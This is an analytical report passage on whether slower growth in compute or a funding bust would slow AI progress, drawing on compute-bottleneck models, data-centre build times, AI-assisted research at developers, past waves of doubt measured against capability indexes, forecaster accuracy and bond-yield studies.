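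Both parts of effective compute then depend on growth in compute, and so does the time horizon. If compute takes twice as long to double, so does the time horizon, and progress slows by 50%. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which human researchers contribute and their numbers keep growing by a factor of 1.6 each year, as OpenAI's staff had. In that version, progress still slowed by about 45%.

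The table compares the two assumptions, starting from fivefold growth in compute and threefold improvement in algorithms. It uses Epoch AI's estimate that chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly change in training spending | Slowdown if algorithms keep improving threefold | Slowdown if algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
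| 5 times | 3.5 times higher | – | – |
| 2.5 times | 1.7 times higher | 26% | 43% |
| 1.5 times | No change | 44% | 75% |
| No growth | A third lower | 59% | 100% |

The bottom right figure is hard to believe, since researchers with a fixed stock of chips would still discover something. In the model, their progress fades gradually rather than stopping at once. But Whitfill and colleagues fitted the model to years when compute grew steadily, so it is least reliable for a severe bust.

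They tested one part of the model on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Models trained with ten times as much compute had time horizons about 2.8 times longer, and this relationship was similar across the models and benchmarks. They don't consider the evidence decisive, because it comes from only two families and the gains seemed to level off among the largest models. The test also can't resolve the dispute about experiments, because it holds algorithms fixed.

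Some evidence suggests that progress depends less on growth in compute. Epoch AI found that its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, although growth in training compute didn't speed up as much. The change coincided roughly with developers' turn to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from three- to fourfold. It attributes the increase to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, and concludes that new methods can raise capability using only a fraction of total training compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by concentrating on the later stages of training a smaller model.

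A new method can bring a burst of progress and then need more compute to go further, so a couple of fast years don't refute the model. The question is whether researchers can replace experiments with more thought. If compute and labour matter equally and can stand in for each other to some extent, as in

rate of discovery = √(experiment compute × labour)

then halving compute slows discovery by 29%, and doubling the labour makes up for it. If every idea needs a fixed number of chip-hours to test, halving compute halves discovery, and extra researchers don't help.

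Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether compute and labour can replace each other in AI research. The two could replace each other in one version of their model, but not in another that allowed for the growing size of the leading models and hence of useful experiments. Laboratories could get better evidence by giving some research teams less compute and measuring how much their work slows.

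### How long the delays could be

Whitfill and colleagues modeled what would happen if OpenAI's compute followed the company's spending projections, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. Growth would stay near its old pace until about 2028 and then slow. AI systems would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than the old trend implied.

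A slowdown would delay harder tasks more. If the time horizon doubles every 7 months until the end of 2027 and every 14 months after that, a milestone originally due in January 2029 arrives a year late, and one due in January 2032 arrives four years late. Whitfill and colleagues find that the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven if the gains from compute also diminish as models get bigger.

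The dates in this scenario are already too late, because AI time horizons have grown faster than the trend the scenario started from. The scenario also describes a slowdown in spending growth that OpenAI was planning for, not a bust.

Even if investors stay confident, training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year for long. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year. Training compute has grown faster partly because developers can take a larger share of the world's chips and use more of their own for a single training run. But a developer that has 12% of the world's AI compute and doubles its share every year would be using nearly all of it after three years. Some of any future slowdown will therefore come from limited chip supply rather than a change in sentiment.

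### Why the slowdown would come late

When chip spending falls, companies keep the chips they already own, so their total computing power can still grow. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a stock of 100 units of computing power becomes 250 in a year, so buyers have added 150. If spending halves the next year, buyers add about 112 units, because each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as it did the year before. The stock then grows 45% instead of 150%, ignoring chips that wear out. Halving spending in one year would be a severe bust, since American telecom companies took three years to cut theirs by half after 2000.

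Construction adds to the delay. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre, which uses about as much power as a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Meta's Hyperion, due by January 2028, should have more than twice the computing power of today's largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. If lenders refused all new projects in December 2026, data centres already under construction could keep opening until late 2028. Developers would then spend months training models on them.

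Buyers usually order chips later than the building that will house them, and chips make up most of a data centre's cost, so a company short of money could finish a data centre and leave part of it empty. A developer that rents its compute could lose access within weeks of a bust if it could no longer pay.

A developer that lost funding could protect its largest training runs for a while. Whitfill and colleagues assume, from an estimate for OpenAI, that training takes about a tenth of research compute and experiments take most of the rest. A developer with 100 units of research compute could raise training from 10 to 50 in a year without any new chips, by cutting experiments from 90 to 50. Its next model might show no sign of the funding loss. The year after, it could at most double its training compute, by using all 100 units, and it would have fewer new algorithms to use because it had run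 fewer experiments.

Hardware also survives the companies that bought it, as British railway lines did. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre-optic network, went bankrupt in 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. Its new owner paid $250 million for a majority stake, and the network kept running. If the creditors of a failed data-centre company rented out its chips for 40% less, a developer with a fixed budget could rent two-thirds more of them. A bust among chip-rental companies might therefore speed up research at developers that still had money.

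Chips lose value much faster than railways or fibre. If performance per dollar keeps improving at the current rate, chips sold in three years will do 3.3 times as much per dollar as today's. Chip rental prices had not started to fall by autumn 2026.

### Which developers could keep spending

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gets its compute from Alphabet. *Google DeepMind After the Merger* (2026) gives Alphabet's 2025 capex as $91.4 billion. Alphabet plans to spend more than twice that in 2026, so it could halve its plan and still spend more than in 2025. Meta also has a large, profitable business to pay for its research. Both companies now spend more on AI than they bring in as cash, so they would probably trim their plans if borrowing became expensive, but they wouldn't have to stop.

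OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on revenue growth and outside investors. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that OpenAI's revenue was growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. OpenAI's revenue has since been flat for two months, which makes it harder to pay for more compute from sales alone. Anthropic has filed to go public, so a weak stock market could reduce how much it raises.

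If only one of these companies ran short of money, the best available AI systems might improve nearly as fast as before. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. At a pace of 14 points a year, Anthropic would have closed that gap in less than two months if OpenAI had stopped.

During a bust, a well-funded developer could also rent chips that other companies no longer needed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half.

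### AI that does AI research

AI systems now do part of the research, which could keep algorithms improving when compute grows more slowly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to measure the effect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index, METR's best estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5-fold to 2.8-fold.

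In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. METR's estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at the 80%.

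Doubling overall progress requires a much larger gain in research. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Algorithms are only one part of effective compute, so if training compute grows no faster than before, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. If research depends equally on labour and experiment compute, tripling its speed with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the required gain at four to nine times initially and perhaps ten by now, because the easiest improvements have gone. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

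By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a Google DeepMind leader, has since said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. If the report is right, a cut in compute would slow Google more than Anthropic, but Google is also better able to keep paying for compute.

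Slower growth in compute matters less if algorithms improve fast enough to double the overall pace of progress. In the earlier example, cutting compute growth from 5x to 2.5x a year slowed progress by 26%. At twice the starting pace, the same cut slows it by 13%. Whitfill and colleagues' model doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that compute rather than labour limits the search for better algorithms.

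However, AI systems that do research also need chips to run. A laboratory that loses half its compute can keep all its human staff, but it has to run fewer of these systems or fewer experiments. Relying on AI for research could therefore make progress more sensitive to funding, especially if researchers can't make up for lost experiments by thinking more.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but METR was studying a company whose compute was still growing quickly. Cotra argues that as ideas get harder to find, the gain from AI has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace of progress. Anthropic could increase that gain with more capable AI researchers or with more of them, and running more of them takes more chips.

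## Whether waves of doubt about AI progress were followed by slowdowns

Any effect of a funding bust on AI progress would take a year or more to appear. Many pessimists claim more directly that progress has already begun to stall. They have made this claim several times since 2018, and researchers kept testing new AI models after each one, so we can check whether progress slowed.

### Choosing the episodes

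Picking episodes from memory would give a biased sample, because people best remember doubts that soon looked wrong. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of current AI methods, published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. It is famous partly because OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 within about a year. Few people would now quote an equally gloomy essay that was followed by a year of little progress.

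The date of a peak in search volume can change as new data arrive, so it is an unstable way to date a wave of doubt, even if it seems neutral. In autumn 2025 the news site AllMind reported that searches for "AI bubble" had peaked in August. BitcoinEthereumNews' *U.S. Google searches for AI bubble skyrockets 950%* then put the peak in the week ending 1 November, when interest was roughly twelve times its level a year earlier. Both reports were probably accurate when they appeared. The phrase "AI bubble" is also more about share prices than about AI progress.

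A looser, more practical rule counts an episode when a dated article or event set off, within weeks, a wide public argument about whether AI was stalling or failing to deliver. Five episodes since 2018 meet this rule, and the search peak of November 2025 makes a sixth. The rule requires judgement and misses quieter doubts.

Two measures, METR's time horizons for software tasks and the Epoch Capabilities Index, cover most of the period. Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The table gives the best result achieved by each date.

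| Start of the doubt | Epoch AI index then | 6 months later | 12 months later | METR time horizon then | Best within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018: predictions of a new winter | – | – | – | – | 2 seconds |
| March 2022: "hitting a wall" | – | – | 126 | 36 seconds | 5 minutes |
| November 2024: reports that scaling had slowed | 137 | 147 | 150 | 20 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
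| August 2025: GPT-5 and failed company pilots | 150 | 156 | 162 | 3 hours 34 minutes | At least 16 hours |
| November 2025: peak in "AI bubble" searches | 150 | 162 | 169 | 3 hours 34 minutes | At least 16 hours |
| October 2026: AI sell-off | 169 | 174 after five weeks | – | Too long to measure | – |

Small differences in the table mean little. Epoch AI's score for GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 in September 2026 to 169 by November. The time horizons are even less precise. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, readings above 16 hours are unreliable, and a model released in April 2026 reached that level. Below 16 hours, the margin of error is often a factor of two in either direction, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). When METR left out publicly available tasks, the reading for Claude Opus 4.6, released in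 February 2026, fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. The lower figure is still twice the reading for GPT-5 six months earlier.

### Doubts about a particular method

Filip Piekniewski, a computer-vision researcher, helped set off the 2018 argument with a blog post called *AI Winter Is Well on Its Way*. He argued that leading systems were using enormously more compute without becoming correspondingly more useful, and that self-driving cars were in trouble. He compared predicting a winter with predicting a stock-market crash, which is almost certain to come at a time nobody can know. Because such a forecast gives no date, no event could refute it.

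He was largely right about cars, since companies missed their targets for driverless taxis by years. But neither of the two measures reaches back to early 2018, so the best check on general progress is GLUE, a set of language tests published the month before his post. The best score was 72.8 in June 2018. It reached 80.5 in October, when Google released a model called BERT, and by June 2019 it had passed the human volunteers' score of 87.1. These gains came from training models on large amounts of ordinary text before teaching them specific tasks, an approach that was just becoming popular when Piekniewski wrote.

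Marcus argued in a 2022 essay that deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, works well when rough answers are good enough and badly when mistakes have serious consequences. He doubted that larger models would become truthful, and he wanted researchers to combine neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols. Less than four months later, Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, where the best published result had been 6.9%. METR's time horizon went from 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, which came out the same month as the essay, to five minutes for GPT-4 a year later. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* extends its index back to December 2021 but advises caution about scores from before 2023, so the table leaves out the 2022 score.

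Marcus's complaint about truthfulness has proved more accurate than his title, because models released much later still invent facts. He has also argued that models that write and run code, as many now do, are a version of the hybrid he asked for.

The doubt of November 2024 was more specific and concerned pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *The Information*, Reuters and Bloomberg reported within a few days of each other that OpenAI and its rivals were getting smaller gains from it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had championed scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had levelled off.

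OpenAI released the model behind many of these reports as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest model, but it scored 138 on the Epoch AI index, below the 143 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had scored two months earlier. It was also less than two points ahead of Google's much cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash. A bet against ever-larger pre-training runs would therefore have done well, but AI progress continued, and the best score rose by almost 14 points in the year after the reports.

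The index doesn't clearly support even the narrower doubt. Models without step-by-step reasoning gained 11 points between February 2024 and February 2025, after gaining almost nothing the year before. Better training data and fine-tuning probably explain part of that gain, and the index can't separate their effect from that of model size.

### Doubts about the payoff

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users found it underwhelming. Later that month, journalists reported on *The GenAI Divide*, a report from a project at MIT, which found that 95% of organisations had got no measurable return from their generative AI pilots. In *The AI vibe shift is upon us*, Morrow (2025) also pointed to a hiring freeze at Meta, though she thought it too soon to declare an AI winter. Kahn (2025) published *Is an ‘AI winter’ coming?* in September, and by October Fortune (2025) was describing company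 projects stuck in "pilot purgatory".

GPT-5's score of 150 was almost exactly on the trend line that Epoch AI later fitted to reasoning models, and 24 points above GPT-4's. But OpenAI had released several models in between, the latest of them two months earlier and only 2.5 points behind. The public was disappointed because it had expected a new version number to bring an unusually large improvement, so in this case disappointment was a poor measure of progress.

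The MIT finding is about whether companies' AI pilots pay off, so neither measure of capability can refute it. A pilot can fail because employees don't use the tool, or because the company can't fit it into its work. METR notes that its tasks are tidier than real jobs, and that AI systems do much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does. That gap may partly explain why companies struggled while scores rose. Doubt about payoffs has held up much better than doubt about progress. In October 2026, more than a year after the MIT report, Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) reported a similar view from Apollo's chief economist, who saw no financial gain outside the technology industry and no sign of faster productivity growth.

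Most of the pessimism in autumn 2026 was also about money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) stressed price wars, expensive training and missing profits. He allowed that the models may be improving, but doubted they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested. One prominent exception was a long-running Stanford study of AI, which concluded in November that scaling was hitting its limits, according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026).

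The day before that article appeared, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which set the record of 174. That was five points above the previous best, or about four months of progress at the usual rate, and at the top of the range of 164 to 174 that Epoch AI's trend projected for mid-November. METR had found that faster growth in training compute wasn't behind Anthropic's recent acceleration, so the improvement may have come mostly from better methods. The release therefore doesn't show that the Stanford study was wrong about scaling.

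In the same weeks, some people in the industry worried instead that AI was advancing too quickly. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reported that many of them were alarmed by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and by evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was proposing a way for companies to coordinate a slowdown. Separate indexes of investors' and researchers' mood could have pointed in opposite directions that November.

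### Whether there was a slowdown to predict

If a slowdown means that the best score on the Epoch AI index gains less than half its usual amount over twelve months, neither wave of doubt was followed by one. The usual gain since September 2024 has been about 14 points a year. The best score rose 13.7 points in the year after the November 2024 reports and 12.5 points in the year after GPT-5. But those two years cover 19 of the 21 months to which Epoch AI fitted its trend. Progress after the doubts was bound to look normal, because the usual gain was calculated mostly from the same period.

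The August 2025 doubters look more accurate when each year is compared with the one before. The index gained 20 points in the year to GPT-5 and 12.5 in the year after it, a literal slowdown of more than a third. But the earlier year was exceptional because it included the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that these models brought a one-off jump as well as a faster trend. The record then rose from 162 in early August 2026 to 174 in November, nearly as much in three months as in the previous twelve. A yearly pace that varies this much would sometimes produce apparent slowdowns without any lasting change.

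The clearest flat stretch began with GPT-4 in March 2023. A year later the best score had risen only 0.3 points, from 126.2 to 126.5, and METR's time horizon was still four minutes. The index had gained about eight points a year on average before April 2024, so this stretch meets the test of less than half the usual gain. However, the scores for those models are uncertain by several points, and the field as a whole was still improving. Anthropic's best model gained seven points between July 2023 and February 2024. The top score barely rose mainly because GPT-4 had been so far ahead of its rivals.

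No wave of doubt came before that flat year. The mood in March 2023 was both excited and alarmed, and more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking developers to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4. The best-timed pessimist was Marcus, who asked in August 2023 whether generative AI would turn out to be a dud. The index gained 3.8 points over the next twelve months, about half the usual amount, but Marcus was writing about the finances and had not predicted this slowdown.

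Judged by the half-the-usual-gain rule, and by the other tests for 2018 and 2022, the doubts of 2018, March 2022, November 2024 and August 2025 were all false alarms. The search peak of November 2025 belongs to the same wave as the August doubts, so it adds little evidence. Four false alarms in a row are limited evidence that doubt doesn't predict slowdowns. If half of all such waves came before slowdowns, four in a row would still be false alarms one time in sixteen, and if a quarter did, about one time in three.

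There is almost no data on how often slowdowns follow waves of doubt. Measuring this would take several real slowdowns, and the period contains at most one debatable case. Doubters' track records therefore don't yet show whether they will be right later, say in 2028, or always be wrong.

Both measures also give more weight to the kinds of work in which AI has improved fastest. Epoch AI compared four measures and found that progress had sped up with reasoning models on three, all weighted towards mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in those fields, so developers can train models by rewarding correct answers. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools. Both series could therefore miss a slowdown in work that is hard to check, such as legal advice or management.

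### What expert forecasters expected

Waves of doubt come mostly from commentators, so specialists' forecasts could be better guides. In early 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, mostly academic researchers. About three-quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work.

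The panel asked whether the present approach would ever match human ability, so that result is not a forecast that progress would stall, though it is often quoted as one. Someone can doubt that the approach will get there and still expect scores to rise quickly for ten years. The question also had no date, and researchers disagree on whether reasoning models count as a current approach or a new one, so nothing that has happened since can settle whether the majority was right.

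Forecasts of particular scores are easier to check. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict results on four benchmarks for mid-2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.1% |

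The forecasters were too pessimistic on three of the four benchmarks, and their error on mathematics was very large. They were too optimistic about resistance to deliberate tampering, which is close to the reliability that Marcus had in mind. Steinhardt said he had expected even slower progress than the forecasters did.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 and checked its short-term forecasts in 2025. One question was whether an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, by 2025. Forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave this a 2.3% chance, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

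Later forecasters knew about these errors and tried to allow for them. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes one forecaster's prediction of the best model's time horizon at the end of 2026. The old trend pointed to a little under 20 hours. The forecaster raised the median to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15. Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours in February. In May, METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which was already above the forecaster's low estimate with nearly eight months left. METR can't measure much beyond 16 hours, so we may never learn how far off the median was.

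Some forecasters have overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, the best-known optimistic forecast of 2025, is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. When they graded it in early 2026, they found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they had described. Progress was still rapid, as they had expected, so this error was much smaller than the one on competition mathematics.

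Forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks far more often than they have overestimated it. An analyst could correct for this by raising the typical forecast, but developers work hardest on the benchmarks that people watch, so scores on those may rise faster than general ability, and the correction might be too large for everything else. The correction is also based on years when progress was fast. Forecasters who extrapolate would overestimate progress at the start of a real slowdown.

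### Bond yields and model releases

Interest rates may show what investors believe about AI progress without a survey. If investors expected AI to make people much richer, they would have less reason to save, so they would want fewer bonds and yields would have to rise to attract buyers. Yields should also rise if investors feared that AI might kill everyone, because savings would be worthless if it did. Good news about AI capabilities should therefore raise long-term yields.

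Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested this on American government bonds. Their latest version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. They proceeded in three steps:

1. Add up the typical daily changes in yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it, allowing for releases whose windows overlap.
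2. Pick random dates instead, with the same number in each year, and repeat the calculation 5,000 times.
3. Count how often the random dates produce a change as large as the real ones did.

Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. With a correction for testing many bonds, random dates would produce such a result about 4% of the time. That figure rises to 13% with a longer window of 30 trading days on each side, so the evidence is decent but not overwhelming. The first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study covered only releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields moved in the same direction around the later releases, which is some evidence that the pattern wasn't an accident of the early data.

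They then split the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. For 17 releases, the typical forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier, and for the other 13 it moved later. Yields fell clearly only around the first group. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares moved about as much around releases as around random dates, which is evidence against treating Nvidia's share price as a gauge of AI progress.

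Falling yields are the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. Under that theory, they would imply that the average release lowered investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that the releases of 2023 and 2024 together would have lowered long-term yields by about 1.5 percentage points, a large drop when the average yield was around 4.25%.

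Björkegren repeated the test with a wider set of 47 models, including 23 open models that anyone could download. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the release of closed models and rose by about the same amount around the release of open ones, so the total effect was close to zero. He found no clear difference in yields between releases that made forecasters more optimistic and those that made them less so. The two studies therefore conflict on whether investors were reacting to the pace of progress. Investors may have been reacting to who would profit from it, or the release dates may have fallen near other news by coincidence.

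*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a reply written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, agrees that yields fell but interprets the fall as optimism about AI. Faster growth raises U.S. tax revenue a lot but government spending only slightly. By official estimates, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Good news about AI would therefore make government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield.

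Andrews and Farboodi say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data, so for now a fall in yields after a release could mean that investors expect either more or less from AI. Yields also move for reasons unrelated to what models can do, as they did on the worst day of the autumn sell-off, when investors fled from shares into bonds.
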